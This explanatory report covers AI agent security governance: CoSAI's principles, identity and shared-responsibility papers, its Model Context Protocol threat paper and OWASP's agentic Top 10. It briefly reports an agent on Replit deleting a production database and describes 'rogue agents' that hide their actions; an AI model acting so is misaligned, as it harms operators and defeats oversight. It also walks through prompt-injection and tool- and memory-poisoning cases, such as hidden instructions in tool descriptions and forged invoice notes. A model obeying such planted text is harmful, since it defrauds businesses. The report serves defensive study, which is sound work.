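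Once the board has three statements from users of a specification, it can also propose the specification as an OASIS Standard. OASIS can then submit the standard to international bodies such as ISO and the ITU. This process has not begun for either of the two 2026 papers.

### Three principles and a refund agent

In July 2025, the committee approved about a page of principles, under which agentic systems should be human-governed and accountable, bounded and resilient, and transparent and verifiable (CoSAI, 2025). CoSAI (2025) published an article alongside them with practical advice on each principle.

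Suppose an online shop has an agent that handles refunds. A customer writes that a $60 kettle arrived broken. The agent looks up the order, confirms that the shop's policy covers the claim and tells the payment system to return the money. Another customer, who also paid $60, includes an instruction in their message to refund $600, written to look like a note from a manager.

For human governance, CoSAI recommends thresholds that trigger a review, so that an employee doesn't have to approve every refund. It warns that people who have to approve everything get tired, and that their approval then protects nobody. If the shop sets its threshold at $100, an employee reviews the $600 refund but not the kettle refund. Before choosing a model, the shop should also agree with the model's developer and the agent's supplier on who is responsible for which failures.

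The shop keeps the agent bounded by giving it access only to the customer's own order and to a refund function that returns money to the original card, up to the price paid. The $600 refund then fails even if the reviewer is careless. Resilience means planning how the agent should fail. For instance, if the order system goes down, the agent could stop issuing refunds and draft them for staff to check.

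For transparency, the shop keeps tamper-proof logs of each message, the agent's plan, its tool calls and the outcome, so an investigator could find the forged note. The shop should also verify that it is using the model and instructions it approved.

A thief could still buy 100 items at $99, report each one broken, and collect $9,900 without reaching the threshold or exceeding a purchase price. To prevent this, the shop would need a limit per customer or monitoring that detects the pattern. CoSAI's advice allows for both measures but doesn't specify either, and it gives no figures. Two shops could therefore follow the principles and have very different protection, and a card company could not test either for conformance. Srinivasan and Rao (2026), who co-chair the steering committee, described CoSAI's guidance on AI coding tools as "principled rather than prescriptive", and that description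 fits this advice too.

### Identity and delegation

Srinivasan and Rao also describe an attack that shows how credentials stolen from one company can expose others. In August 2025 attackers used tokens stolen from Drift, a chatbot platform, to enter its customers' accounts at Salesforce, which stores sales records. Over ten days they searched the data of more than 700 organisations, including Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler, two of CoSAI's Premier Sponsors. The tokens never expired, and the attackers' requests looked just like Drift's normal requests.

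CoSAI's steering committee approved *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) on 20 March. The paper is much more specific than the principles. It uses MUST and SHOULD, and its nine core rules include a separate identity for every agent and a check at every step of a task, not only at the first gateway. High-risk agents must use short-lived credentials, which would have made Drift's tokens far less useful to a thief.

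An agent has some permissions of its own and borrows others from the person it acts for. Its token names both the agent and that person, as in King and colleagues' scheme, so the logs show who asked and which agent acted. Suppose a support worker who may refund up to $200 passes a claim to an agent, which asks a second agent to check for fraud. Permissions must never grow and should shrink at each step, so the second agent might get permission only to read the order. If the worker's authority ends, both agents should lose theirs.

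CoSAI illustrates the scheme with an agent that pays invoices, much like the wholesaler's. In its sample rule, the agent may make a payment if all of these hold:

- the agent and the employee it acts for have the right roles
- the amount is no more than 5,000
- the supplier is on an approved list
- the risk score is below 70

This rule might not have protected the wholesaler from the sixth invoice, which came from a genuine supplier and changed only the bank account. The rule doesn't check bank accounts, so a small payment would pass unless the new account raised the risk score or the payment system took account numbers from its own records. The rule is only an illustration, and the wholesaler could add a condition on the account, but a company that copied the rule unchanged would be exposed to one of the most familiar kinds of invoice fraud.

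The paper is also inconsistent about shared accounts. CoSAI blames them for logs that don't show who acted and tells companies to eliminate them in the first phase of adoption, but it allows a "crew" of cooperating agents to share one service account.

Ian Molloy of IBM, who co-leads the workstream, acknowledged in a press release carried by WBOC, *Coalition for Secure AI Unveils New Agentic Identity and Security Research* (2026), that an agent with correct credentials can still do harm. Resilient Cyber's *Identity Is the Agentic AI Problem* praises the paper's architectural principles and design patterns but says the paper does not solve the problem.

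Companies still lack a common way to describe what a credential proves. *Agent Credentials*, a later proposal on CoSAI's GitHub pages, says that issuers use different formats, identifiers and schemas, so every pair of companies needs a custom connection.

### Dividing responsibility

CoSAI's board approved the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* on 26 May 2026. The framework is meant to establish in advance which company is responsible for which failure. It divides an AI system into five layers (business and usage, information, application, platform, and model provider) and calls for exactly one accountable party for each component.

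CoSAI gives the example of a customer-service chatbot that leaks personal data after a prompt injection. Several companies can be accountable for such an incident, each for a different control. The model provider is responsible for how well the model resists the attack and for documenting known weaknesses. The platform provider is responsible for keeping customers' systems separate. The application developer should have built controls to keep the chatbot away from the data, and the company that deployed the chatbot should have decided which data it could reach.

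Accountability also shifts as agents become more independent. When a person starts every action, the user's organisation is accountable. When the agent carries out plans that a person has approved, or works under supervision, the application developer is accountable. For the most independent agents, the developer and the supplier of the agent platform have "shared accountability". This conflicts with the rule of one accountable party for the agents whose failures would be hardest to investigate.

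The framework also specifies the evidence each party should keep, so it is closer to a testable baseline than the principles are. Companies should test every quarter that a person can override supervised agents. They should test the off switch for the most independent agents monthly or after each deployment.

These tests depend on a scale of autonomy from L0 to L5, which CoSAI's two papers define differently. The identity paper gives a scheduled data transfer as an example of L0 (no autonomy), while the responsibility framework gives scheduled reports as an example of L4, where people deal only with exceptions. The board approved the framework within ten weeks of the steering committee approving the identity paper. A supplier that describes its agent as L3 would have to specify which paper's definition it is using.

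In the framework, CoSAI leaves penalties to laws and contracts, and advises companies to write the consequences of a failure into their agreements with suppliers. A bank may be able to insist on such a clause, but a small shop that buys access to a model on standard terms probably can't. The shop could then bear the loss even if it knows which company was at fault.

### What free participation changes

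CoSAI says technical participation is free and open to all developers, and this has clearly affected who writes its papers. Six of the nine contributors to the responsibility framework listed no employer, including the three credited equally as authors. One of the six, Bill Stout, had appeared in the identity paper as an employee of the software company ServiceNow, so the lack of a listed employer doesn't prove that a contributor was independent. In the identity paper, 16 of the 17 contributors listed a company. Participation still takes time, which a large employer can pay for.

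Outsiders have the most influence while a document is still a draft. Under lazy consensus, an objection from a student stops a change from passing automatically, just as one from Google does. Once the document is finished, the sponsors on the steering committee can vote it down. For example, if contributors persuaded the workstream to include a requirement that model developers publish how often prompt injection succeeds against their models, the sponsors could still reject it. The text would remain public, because OASIS forbids anyone to delete contributions from a project's public files, and the open licences would let the contributors publish it elsewhere.

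A reasonable argument for giving sponsors the votes is that they include the companies that would have to carry out much of the guidance. Srinivasan and Rao argue that the discussions carry weight because rival vendors rarely agree on AI security. But sponsors don't promise to follow what they approve, and CoSAI notes in the responsibility framework that its views are not necessarily those of all members.

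Model signing is a small test of whether companies adopt what CoSAI approves. In September 2025 CoSAI released a specification for digital signatures that let users check that nobody has altered a model's files. Srinivasan and Rao reported that by April 2026 only NVIDIA's model catalogue and IBM's Granite models came with these signatures. Both companies sponsor CoSAI, but so do Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which also release models for download.

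### OWASP, the Cloud Security Alliance and the AI Alliance

In March 2025 the board voted unanimously to offer a steering committee seat to OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks. OWASP would be the first member from outside the sponsors, according to *CosAI welcomes OWASP!*, a message to OWASP colleagues (van der Veer, 2025). By its second anniversary, CoSAI was also welcoming the Cloud Security Alliance and the AI Alliance to the committee, citing alignment between the organisations' work (CoSAI, 2026).

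That is probably their main contribution. The Cloud Security Alliance published its own model of shared responsibility for AI in 2023 and a scale of agent autonomy in January 2026, and CoSAI's framework cites both. With a seat on the committee, the Alliance can object to a conflicting definition before CoSAI publishes it and can take agreed definitions back to its members.

The three non-sponsor seats add little voting power. If they hold three of 23 votes, they cannot pass a document alone or block one that the sponsors agree on. Their best source of influence is the committee's single vote on the board, which must go to someone in a non-sponsor seat. That person could object during a consensus call to press the other members to discuss the matter or vote on it.

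The three newcomers are not all independent of the sponsors. IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance in 2023, and IBM already qualifies for its own seat. The limit of one vote per legal entity doesn't address this kind of influence. CoSAI has described the non-sponsor seats as places for academic, non-profit and government bodies, but none of the newcomers is a university or a public agency. A business that only buys agents, like the online shop, can comment on every draft, but it gets a board vote only if it pays to become a sponsor.

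## The Coalition's security paper on the Model Context Protocol

CoSAI's principles and responsibility framework apply to all agents. In January 2026, CoSAI also released a paper on one technology, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI applications to tools and data. The protocol's maintainers publish a dated list of changes with each revision, so anyone can check which of CoSAI's recommendations they adopted and whether they did so before or after the paper came out.

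### Hosts, clients and servers

Developers who want ten applications to work with ten services can add MCP support once to each of the 20 programs, instead of building what might be 100 separate connections.

The host is the application that runs the agent, which in the wholesaler example is the harness. The host has a separate client for each service it connects to, and each service has a server. When the client sends a *tools/list* request, the accounting service's server returns the name, description and input format of each tool it offers, such as one for looking up unpaid invoices. The host adds this information to the model's input. If the model chooses the invoice tool, the client sends a *tools/call* request, the server looks up the invoices, and the host gives the model the result.

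The model therefore reads tool descriptions from the server's owner and tool results that may include text from outsiders, such as the thief's invoice. Either can contain a prompt injection.

CoSAI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) distinguishes three ways of deploying the protocol. In the all-local pattern, client and server run on the same computer, for example when a programmer's code editor uses a server to read files. They usually pass text to each other through stdio (standard input and output). The server typically has all the user's privileges, so a malicious one can read whatever the user can. CoSAI considers this pattern suitable for development and personal use, and advises running the server in a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach.

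In the single-tenant pattern, the client connects over a network to a remote server that serves only one customer. Security then depends on the cloud provider as well as the user's machine, and the client and server need to authenticate each other and encrypt their traffic. In the multi-tenant pattern, many customers share one server, as the accounting service's customers probably would. A flaw in how the server separates them can expose one company's records to another. CoSAI recommends choosing a server hosted by the service's own provider, such as GitHub's server for GitHub, over one from a third party.

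These patterns also determine how much a customer can do to protect itself. A company can sandbox a local server, but it has to trust the provider of a shared server to isolate customers from one another.

### Twelve categories and 34 threats

CoSAI sorts the threats to an MCP deployment into 12 categories.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Authentication and identity | An attacker poses as a legitimate client |
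| Access control | A tool has more permissions than its task needs |
| Input validation | A file path in a request leads outside the permitted folder |
| Boundary between data and instructions | A tool's description contains hidden instructions |
| Data protection | Personal data ends up in error logs |
| Integrity checks | Someone alters a tool after the company has approved it |
| Sessions and transport | An attacker intercepts traffic between client and server |
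| Network isolation | A server meant for one machine accepts connections from outside |
| Trust and privilege design | A developer relies on the model to use a dangerous tool safely |
| Resource limits | An attacker triggers so many calls that the company faces a huge bill |
| Supply chain and lifecycle | A company installs a malicious server from a public repository |
| Logging and monitoring | Nobody can trace an action back to the request that caused it |

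CoSAI numbers the individual threats from 1 to 34, though the paper's abstract puts the total at "almost forty". Seven are specific to MCP, including altered tool descriptions and "shadow" servers that employees set up without telling the security team. Eight are known threats that take a new form in MCP, such as approval fatigue, which CoSAI also warns about in its advice on its principles. The other 19, more than half the list, are conventional threats, such as stolen credentials, that a security team would recognise without knowing about MCP.

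CoSAI still argues that MCP needs its own threat model, because existing frameworks assume that a system's components follow predefined logic, whereas MCP relies on a language model for decisions that affect security. This is a fair point, but CoSAI doesn't clearly separate new threats from old ones. It classes "resource content poisoning", in which an attacker hides instructions in data that a server retrieves, as specific to MCP. The wholesaler's sixth invoice would be an example. But it classes prompt injection as a known threat in a new form, and its definition of prompt injection also covers instructions hidden in retrieved data. Two companies could therefore record the same attack under different headings, which would make their incident figures hard to combine.

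### A misleading tool description

CoSAI defines tool poisoning, threat number 2, as malicious modification of a tool's metadata, configuration or description. The altered information reaches the client through *tools/list*.

Suppose the wholesaler adds a currency converter from a developer it does not know. The tool's description covers how to convert an amount, but it also includes an instruction to put the supplier's bank details in every request. An employee sees only the tool's name and a correct exchange rate. The model receives the whole description and may follow that instruction, sending the bank details to the developer.

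CoSAI's controls start before anyone installs the converter. The company should review the converter's security, add it to a list of approved servers and verify the signature on its code. The review could catch the instruction if someone reads the description, but the signature check wouldn't, because a signature proves only who published the code and that nobody has changed it since.

The host should treat the description as untrusted and screen it for injected instructions. The protocol's specification also treats descriptions as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Some attacks will get past the screening, so CoSAI also recommends strict input formats and tools with a single narrow purpose. A converter that accepts only an amount and two currency codes has no field for bank details. But the wholesaler would have to enforce that format itself, because a malicious server supplies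 its own. CoSAI lists tampering with the format as a separate threat, "full schema poisoning", which can include hidden parameters.

Finally, the host should log each tool call with its parameters and the prompt that led to it. An investigator could then find out which tool received the bank details, although logging doesn't prevent the first leak.

CoSAI also recommends trusted execution environments, areas of a processor that even the machine's operator cannot read or alter. A client can use them to verify which code a server is running. This helps if a criminal tampers with an honest developer's server, but it does not protect against a developer who wrote the malicious description.

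A tool can also become malicious after the company has approved it. For a local server, the company can lock the version it uses and check the file against a stored fingerprint. With a remote server, the company never holds the code, so the provider can change a tool's description at any time. The host could keep a copy of the approved description and request a new review when the text changes. The Model Context Protocol's Security Interest Group, an open forum for people working on the protocol, includes this problem in its scope but has not yet decided whether to treat such a change as an ordinary update, a reason to seek approval again or a security event.

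The controls are much more concrete than CoSAI's one-page principles, but they are hard to use as a minimum standard. In one list, CoSAI says all organisations "must" run MCP clients and servers in trusted execution environments. Elsewhere, it asks providers of shared servers for the related proof only "when possible". CoSAI also considers it appropriate for a programmer to run a local server on an ordinary laptop, which would break the first rule.

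In *Add Security Assurance Profiles as Section 3.3 of MCP Security Whitepaper*, Kale (2026) of Cisco proposed in April to sort the controls into four levels: sandbox, internal, production and regulated. Each level would set requirements in eight areas, such as identity, isolation and logging. A bank could then ask a supplier to meet the regulated level without demanding the same of a programmer testing an idea. This would bring the whitepaper much closer to a baseline that someone could assess.

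### The incidents CoSAI cites

CoSAI's three examples of security failures in MCP deployments include flaws at Asana, which makes project-management software, and in AI Engine, a WordPress plugin. The Asana flaw mixed data between customers in May 2025 and affected up to 1,000 companies. The AI Engine flaw let attackers gain extra privileges through MCP and affected more than 100,000 sites. A patch for it came out on 18 June 2025.

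The third example involves Supabase, a database provider. Researchers showed that instructions in a customer's support ticket could make a coding tool such as Cursor reveal private database tables. The tool had direct access to the database and far more permissions than it needed.

In a summary on its website, CoSAI calls all three cases "production incidents", but the Supabase case was a demonstration. The figures for the other two count the organisations a flaw reached or exposed, and CoSAI does not report how many of the WordPress sites were attacked.

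The Asana and WordPress flaws came from failing to separate customers or check permissions, which can happen in any online service. Only the demonstration depended on a model treating data as instructions. Three cases are too few to estimate how common each threat is, but they suggest that a company new to MCP should get ordinary access control right before it buys specialised defences.

### Dating the paper and its second version

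Molloy and Wampler (2025) summarised the paper for the AI Alliance in *Securing the Model Context Protocol*. In their chapter, dated 16 September 2025, they write that CoSAI's board had already approved the paper, but the approval date in the paper is 8 January 2026.

The January date is almost certainly right. CoSAI cites the protocol's revision of 25 November 2025, including a change to permissions that first appeared there, so it cannot have finished the text in September. OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Extensive Taxonomy for Model Context Protocol Security* (2026) announced the release on 27 January. Molloy and Wampler also give the final count of 34 threats, divided into seven, eight and 19. They most likely first published the chapter in September and rewrote it after the approval without changing the date.

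The approved paper still has the heading "Status: Draft", and CoSAI soon began a second version. Kale submitted his four levels to a project branch named for that version. After the protocol's maintainers released a draft of their July 2026 revision, Molloy posted *Update MCP Security Whitepaper for 2026-07-28* under the username imolloy, listing 14 updates that the paper needed. His list shows nobody assigned to the work, and CoSAI does not appear to have released the second version.

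### The paper and the protocol's revisions

CoSAI wrote the paper mainly for companies that use MCP, but also included recommendations for the protocol itself. The table compares the paper's advice with the protocol revisions of June 2025, November 2025 and July 2026.

| CoSAI's advice, January 2026 | What the protocol's maintainers did | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Do not forward a user's token to another service | Tied tokens to a particular server in June 2025 | Before the paper |
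| Request only the permissions a task needs | Let clients request permissions in stages from November 2025 | Before the paper |
| Use Dynamic Client Registration where a server cannot register in advance | Recommended another method in November 2025 and deprecated this one in July 2026 | Began before the paper, in the opposite direction |
| Use the Roots feature to help isolate servers | Deprecated Roots in July 2026 | After the paper, in the opposite direction |
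| Trace actions with the OpenTelemetry standard | Fixed the names of the trace fields in July 2026 | After the paper, but from an earlier proposal |
| Protect sessions from hijacking | Removed sessions in July 2026 | After the paper, but from an earlier plan |
| Verify signatures on server code | Did not add a requirement in any of the three revisions | Not adopted |

The first row concerns OAuth, a standard that lets an application act for a user without learning the user's password. The application instead gets a token that states what it may do. Suppose the wholesaler's accounting server receives an employee's token and forwards it to a bank. The bank cannot tell whether the employee's own application or the accounting server sent it, and a thief who breaks into the server can also use the token. CoSAI tells servers to exchange the token for a new one that covers only the task. The Model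 Context Protocol (2025) project had already, in June 2025, required clients to specify which server a token is for and published its first page of security advice. CoSAI's warning about forwarded tokens links to that page.

CoSAI also drew on the protocol's documents for its account of the "confused deputy", a program that an attacker tricks into misusing its authority. The protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains how this can happen when an MCP server connects many clients to an outside service under one shared identity. A user approves the connection once, and the service stores a cookie recording the approval. An attacker then registers a new client and sends the user a link. The service finds the cookie and skips the approval screen, and the attacker gets a code that gives access to the user's account. To prevent this, the server has to ask for approval separately for each client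 and send codes only to the exact address the client registered.

The permissions change in the second row appears in the November 2025 list from the Model Context Protocol (2025) project. The paper attributes the change to the November revision, but three months later CoSAI (2026) wrongly dated it to June.

Only the July 2026 revision could have been a response to the approved paper, and two items in its change list (Model Context Protocol, 2026) look like matches. One standardizes the names of the fields that let an investigator follow a request from one company's software to another's. This proposal almost certainly came before the paper, because it is number 414, the permissions change that the maintainers adopted in November 2025 is number 835, and the project's proposal numbers come from GitHub, which assigns them in sequence. Several developers were also already using the same field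 names.

The other apparent match is the removal of sessions. Under the old rules, a server gave each client an identifier to attach to its later requests, and a thief who obtained the identifier could pose as the client. The draft removes the identifier, but security was not the main reason. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project wrote that any copy of a server can now answer any request, which makes large services easier to run. It had set out the plan in December 2025, before CoSAI's board approved the paper. *MCP Is Growing Up* (2026), from AAIF, the foundation that now hosts the protocol, also promoted the draft mainly as making MCP easier to run and extend.

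The change also moved part of the risk to handles. A server that needs to remember something between requests can issue a handle, such as a shopping-basket number, which the model sends back later. If the server doesn't check who owns the basket, anyone who guesses the number can open it. The protocol's security advice now forbids servers from accepting a handle as proof of identity.

The July revision's clearest new protection, which was not in CoSAI's advice on tokens, addresses attacks on MCP clients that deal with many login servers. An attacker can trick such a client into sending a code from one server to another. Clients must now check the name of the server that issued the code whenever the response includes it. Login servers *should* include the name but don't have to, so for now the protection works only when they do. The maintainers expect to require clients to reject responses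 without a name in a future version.

Neither the July change list nor the announcement of the revision credits CoSAI. Advice may have passed between the two groups informally. CoSAI worked on the paper with the protocol's maintainers, and staff from Anthropic, which started MCP, took part in both efforts. The protocol's Security Interest Group also lists CoSAI and OWASP among the outside bodies it works with on security advice. But the documented influence is mostly that of the protocol on the paper. CoSAI now has to revise its advice on Roots, which Molloy listed, and on Dynamic Client Registration, which the maintainers deprecated in the final revision but not in the draft he worked from.

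### From Anthropic to the Linux Foundation

The protocol's governance changed while CoSAI was working on the paper. The November 2025 revision set up a formal governance structure with working groups and interest groups. Late that year, according to the protocol's blog, Anthropic donated the protocol to the newly formed Agentic AI Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. The stated aim was to keep the protocol's governance neutral between vendors.

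By July 2026, many developers depended on the maintainers' decisions. The Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement reported almost half a billion monthly downloads of the main software kits for building MCP clients and servers. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), published the same day, reported over 400 million, four times the figure at the start of the year. The number of working servers must be far smaller, because a single project can download a kit thousands of times during automated testing.

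The maintainers can enforce their rules in a way that CoSAI cannot. A proposal to change the standard now becomes final only once the project's conformance suite, a set of automatic tests, includes a test for it. The project uses the same suite to grade its official software kits, and the Ruby kit passed every test. If the maintainers added a CoSAI recommendation to the specification, it would therefore come with a test, and developers would get support for it when they updated their kit.

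The tests apply to the kits, so they cannot show whether a company gave its server too many permissions. The new rules also require at least 12 months between deprecating a feature and removing it, which gives developers time to adapt but also lets them keep using a feature the maintainers have advised against.

### Running commands through a local server

In April 2026, the security company OX Security challenged the maintainers over a design choice that affects many of those developers. A host starts a local server by running a command from its configuration. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reported that the official kits run this command without checking what it does. An outsider who can change the configuration can make the host's machine run almost anything.

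OX found products in which outsiders could do so. Some let users enter the configuration on a web page, in several cases without logging in. In the code editor Windsurf, a prompt injection could run the attacker's command without any action by the user. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* traces the research to one such product, GPT Researcher, which let developers set up their own local server.

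OX's headline figures are 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable servers, but the second is an upper estimate, and OX sells software that detects the problem. What its team demonstrated directly is more modest, though still serious. It ran commands on six live platforms and listed flaws in ten products. The list marked three of the ten as patched. (OX counts ten public vulnerability numbers, but two of the products have the same one.)

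OX asked Anthropic to change the design. According to OX, Anthropic declined, calling the behaviour "expected" and input checking the developer's job. The Model Context Protocol security policy gives a similar rationale: anyone who runs a malicious local server has already let it run code on their machine, so the kit is not designed to protect one side of a stdio connection from the other. The policy states that the kit's stdio transport "is not a sandbox" and leaves isolation to whoever deploys the server. It does accept reports of flaws that an attacker can reach over a remote connection.

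The maintainers have a reasonable argument. Most programming languages have a function that runs commands, and when a website passes a visitor's text to it, the website's developers are responsible. But when ten products have the same flaw, a safer default in the kit would protect more people than ten separate patches, because it would also protect users of products that nobody has tested.

OX proposed that the kits run only commands from an approved list, or only those a server has declared in advance, and claimed that one such change would instantly protect every product built on them. OX's own findings cast doubt on this claim, because it got around an approved list in Upsonic, one of the ten products, through the arguments of a permitted command. An approved list would make attacks harder, but products would still need a sandbox.

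The protocol's maintainers require clients that offer one-click installation of a local server to show the user the full command and get explicit approval before running it. This helps a programmer who is about to install a malicious server, but it does little for a website that accepts configurations from strangers, because the person approving the command may be the attacker.

CoSAI's paper had covered part of this problem three months earlier. It strongly recommended stdio for local servers, because web connections expose them to a different attack, and it also advised a sandbox. Using stdio alone would have given a company no protection from the flaw that OX described, but the sandbox would have limited the damage.

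In May, the US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) warned that attackers can easily run their own code if an MCP system executes what users supply. It called for more careful implementation, better validation tools and clearer protocol specifications.

### What surveys of MCP servers can show

If the paper has reduced risk, companies should be running their servers more securely. The available figures show a poor starting point. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, reported that only 8.5% of the MCP servers surveyed by the security firm Astrix used OAuth. Hyrax took the figure from Microsoft's App Service team, so it is third-hand.

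A low rate of OAuth use doesn't show that most deployments broke the protocol's rules. Hyrax concluded that it did, reasoning that the November 2025 revision had made OAuth mandatory for servers that clients reach over the web. But OAuth in MCP is for web connections, so a local server that uses stdio has no reason to use it, and a survey that counted many local servers would find a low rate even if every remote one were secure. CoSAI's paper also describes authentication in MCP as optional, and the protocol's current security advice supports this reading by setting rules for servers "that implement authorization". A remote server with no login may therefore conform to the protocol. A shared baseline could close this gap by requiring authentication for any server that holds private data.

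OX tested another weak point, the online registries where developers find servers. It submitted a harmless imitation of a malicious server to 11 registries, and nine accepted it. The test was small, but it directly checked whether registries screen their entries. CoSAI had already advised companies to use private repositories with their own approval process, and the result suggests that the advice was sound, though it doesn't show how many companies followed it.

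After presenting the paper at the 2026 RSA security conference, members of the CoSAI workstream wrote that forwarding a user's token was the most common mistake they saw in live deployments, though they gave no count. If they are right, the mistake was still widespread months after the protocol's developers had forbidden it and CoSAI had repeated the warning.

None of these figures compares servers before and after the paper, so they are not evidence that it changed anything. A better study would examine the same group of remote servers in late 2025 and again a year later, and compare companies that used CoSAI's guidance with similar companies that did not. No one appears to have published such a study. Researchers would still have to separate the paper's effect from those of the NSA's advice and the July revision, which could improve or worsen the results. Hyrax warns that developers who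 remove sessions without checking credentials on every request will make their servers less secure.

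## OWASP's list of the ten main risks in agentic applications

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) ranks ten risks for agents of every kind, while CoSAI's MCP paper lists 34 threats for a single protocol. OWASP is a non-profit foundation best known for a similar list of flaws in web applications, and it has a seat on CoSAI's steering committee.

### Individuals instead of company seats

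The foundation's members elect its seven-person governing board to two-year terms, according to OWASP's *Global Board*. The agentic list comes from one of the foundation's volunteer projects, the GenAI Security Project, which has its own board and rules. Under OWASP's *Project Governance*, anyone can join a working group, and individuals earn positions by contributing over time. Unlike Premier Sponsors at CoSAI, companies cannot get a seat by paying.

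Anyone can also propose a change. Like CoSAI, the project uses lazy consensus, but it allows as little as 72 hours for objections. If people can't agree, the dispute goes to the leader of the initiative (the project's term for a piece of work), then to the core management team and finally to the board. Anyone can join the discussion, but only initiative leaders, the core team and the board have binding votes.

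The leaders largely choose their own successors. The board and core team elect new board members and approve the initiatives whose leaders join the core team. Ordinary volunteers have no binding vote on either decision, and the board can rewrite the rules on its own. Unlike CoSAI's rules, these don't limit the number of seats per company, so one company's employees could hold several posts.

### How the ten risks were chosen

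The project's Agentic Security Initiative began publishing a catalogue of threats to agents in February 2025, and its volunteers built the Top 10 on that work. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) describe leading the effort in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. They released an early draft to the public, received thousands of comments and revised the text before publishing it in December 2025. They count hundreds of contributors, while OWASP (2025) counts more than 100 in its press release.

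Some of the people consulted came from companies that buy agents. The slide deck *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) lists JPMorgan, Airbus and the pest-control company Rentokil, along with technology firms and public agencies.

A board of experts then reviewed the list. Six of the 11 reviewers in Sotiropoulos's slides worked for Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Oracle or the agent-security company Zenity. Two came from the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, and one from NIST. OWASP's press release also includes the European Commission among the bodies represented, but neither the slides nor OWASP's *Agentic Security Initiative* page lists anyone from the Commission. The closest match is Alejandro Saucedo, an engineer at the retailer Zalando who has advised the EU. The web page lists Scott Clinton and Steve Wilson, the project's two co-chairs, so that version of the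 board included two people reviewing their own project's work. The project's rules make such boards optional and advisory, with no veto.

It is less clear how OWASP ranked the risks. Sotiropoulos says the method combined real incidents and exploits with expert views, but neither his slides nor the leaders' article gives a vote count or scoring formula, so readers can't tell why tool misuse ranks second and rogue agents tenth.

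The leaders call the risks "not theoretical", and in their article they name a case for each of six of the ten. They name none for identity abuse, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures or misplaced human trust. Some of the cases are demonstrations and others are actual losses. The security firm Positive Security showed that a web page could make an agent called Auto-GPT run an attacker's commands, while an agent on Replit, a coding platform, deleted a production database.

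### The ten risks

| Code | OWASP's name | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent Goal Hijack | An attacker's text gives the agent a new aim. For example, a hidden instruction in an email makes an assistant send out old messages |
| ASI02 | Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a permitted tool harmfully, such as deleting valid records that an attacker has described as old |
| ASI03 | Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent acts with more authority than it should have, often through credentials inherited from a user or another agent |
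| ASI04 | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | The agent loads a tool, model or prompt that someone has tampered with |
| ASI05 | Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs harmful code |
| ASI06 | Memory and Context Poisoning | False information in the agent's memory distorts its later work |
| ASI07 | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Someone forges, alters or replays a message between agents |
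| ASI08 | Cascading Failures | One error spreads as linked agents act on it |
| ASI09 | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A convincing answer from an agent leads a person to approve something harmful |
| ASI10 | Rogue Agents | An agent departs from its purpose and acts on its own, sometimes hiding what it did |

The entries overlap. The wholesaler's sixth payment was both a goal hijack and a misuse of the payment tool. To illustrate ASI09, Sotiropoulos describes an assistant that tells a finance worker it has checked a supplier payment. The check relied on a poisoned memory, and the worker approves a fraudulent payment as a result. This incident could also be classified under ASI06. The overlap does no harm when a company uses the list to think of possible attacks, but if someone ranks the risks by counting incidents, the ranking will depend partly on how they classify each one.

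### From two of the risks to their controls

Unlike the attack on the sixth invoice, memory poisoning can cause damage weeks later. Suppose the wholesaler's agent keeps notes on its suppliers. A thief emails that a supplier has changed banks and that the finance team has confirmed it, and the agent stores this as a fact. Three weeks later, a genuine invoice arrives. A scan finds no hidden text in it, but the agent uses the thief's account number from its notes.

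Sotiropoulos recommends isolating and encrypting memory, and validating anything from outside before the agent stores it. Isolation could stop notes from one supplier's emails from affecting payments to another, but here the false note concerns the supplier being paid. Encryption protects the notes from someone who breaks into the storage, but it doesn't help when the agent itself writes the false note. Validation therefore matters most, and it is also the hardest, because the email may look plausible. The simplest form would forbid the agent from storing bank details and make it take them from a record that only staff can change. Sotiropoulos also advises logging where information came from, which would let an investigator trace the false note to the email.

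A cascading failure can happen without an attacker. In Sotiropoulos's example, a monitoring agent mistakes ordinary traffic on a company's network for the start of an attack. Other agents trust its alert and follow their standard procedures, which include disconnecting computers, so the company shuts down its own systems. OWASP recommends signing messages to protect against forgery, but signatures would not help here because the alert came from the real monitoring agent.

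The controls recommended here, such as rate limits and dividing agents into separate groups, limit how far an error can spread. For example, the company might let its agents disconnect five computers every ten minutes and require a person to approve any more. A false alarm about 200 computers would then take only five offline in the first ten minutes. In a real attack, the other 195 would stay connected during that time unless someone quickly approved disconnecting them. Sotiropoulos gives no figures, and the right limit depends on whether false alarms or slow responses do the company more harm.

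### Scoring an agent with the maturity framework

In June 2026 the project published a framework for judging whether a company's oversight is adequate for the agents it runs. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026), the framework places each agent on two scales, the first of which covers the type of agent.

| Level | Type of agent |
|---|---|
| AT0 | Tools that staff use without the organisation's knowledge or approval |
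| AT1 | An assistant built into a supplier's product and controlled by the supplier |
| AT2 | An AI platform connected to the organisation's data that cannot run arbitrary code |
| AT3 | An agent that staff set up with little or no programming and that acts on real data |
| AT4 | An agent that writes and runs code |
| AT5 | An agent built in-house, whose identity, tools and limits the organisation controls |

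The second scale measures governance. At Level 0, the organisation hasn't recognised that agents pose distinct risks. At Level 1, it runs pilot projects without defining what the agents may decide. Level 2 requires formal policies, a named owner and human approval for high-impact decisions, but monitoring is only periodic. At Level 3, staff can monitor agents in real time and stop them, and software enforces the policies.

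The wholesaler built its payment agent, so the agent belongs at AT5 even though the model comes from a supplier. If employees approve large payments, the finance director is responsible for the agent, and someone reads the logs once a month, the wholesaler is at Level 2. It looks up AT5 and Level 2 in a table. Green means governance matches the deployment, yellow means the people responsible may not see everything the agent does, and red means governance falls short. Ariel Fogel of Pillar Security, who co-led the report, advised organisations not to operate in the red cells.

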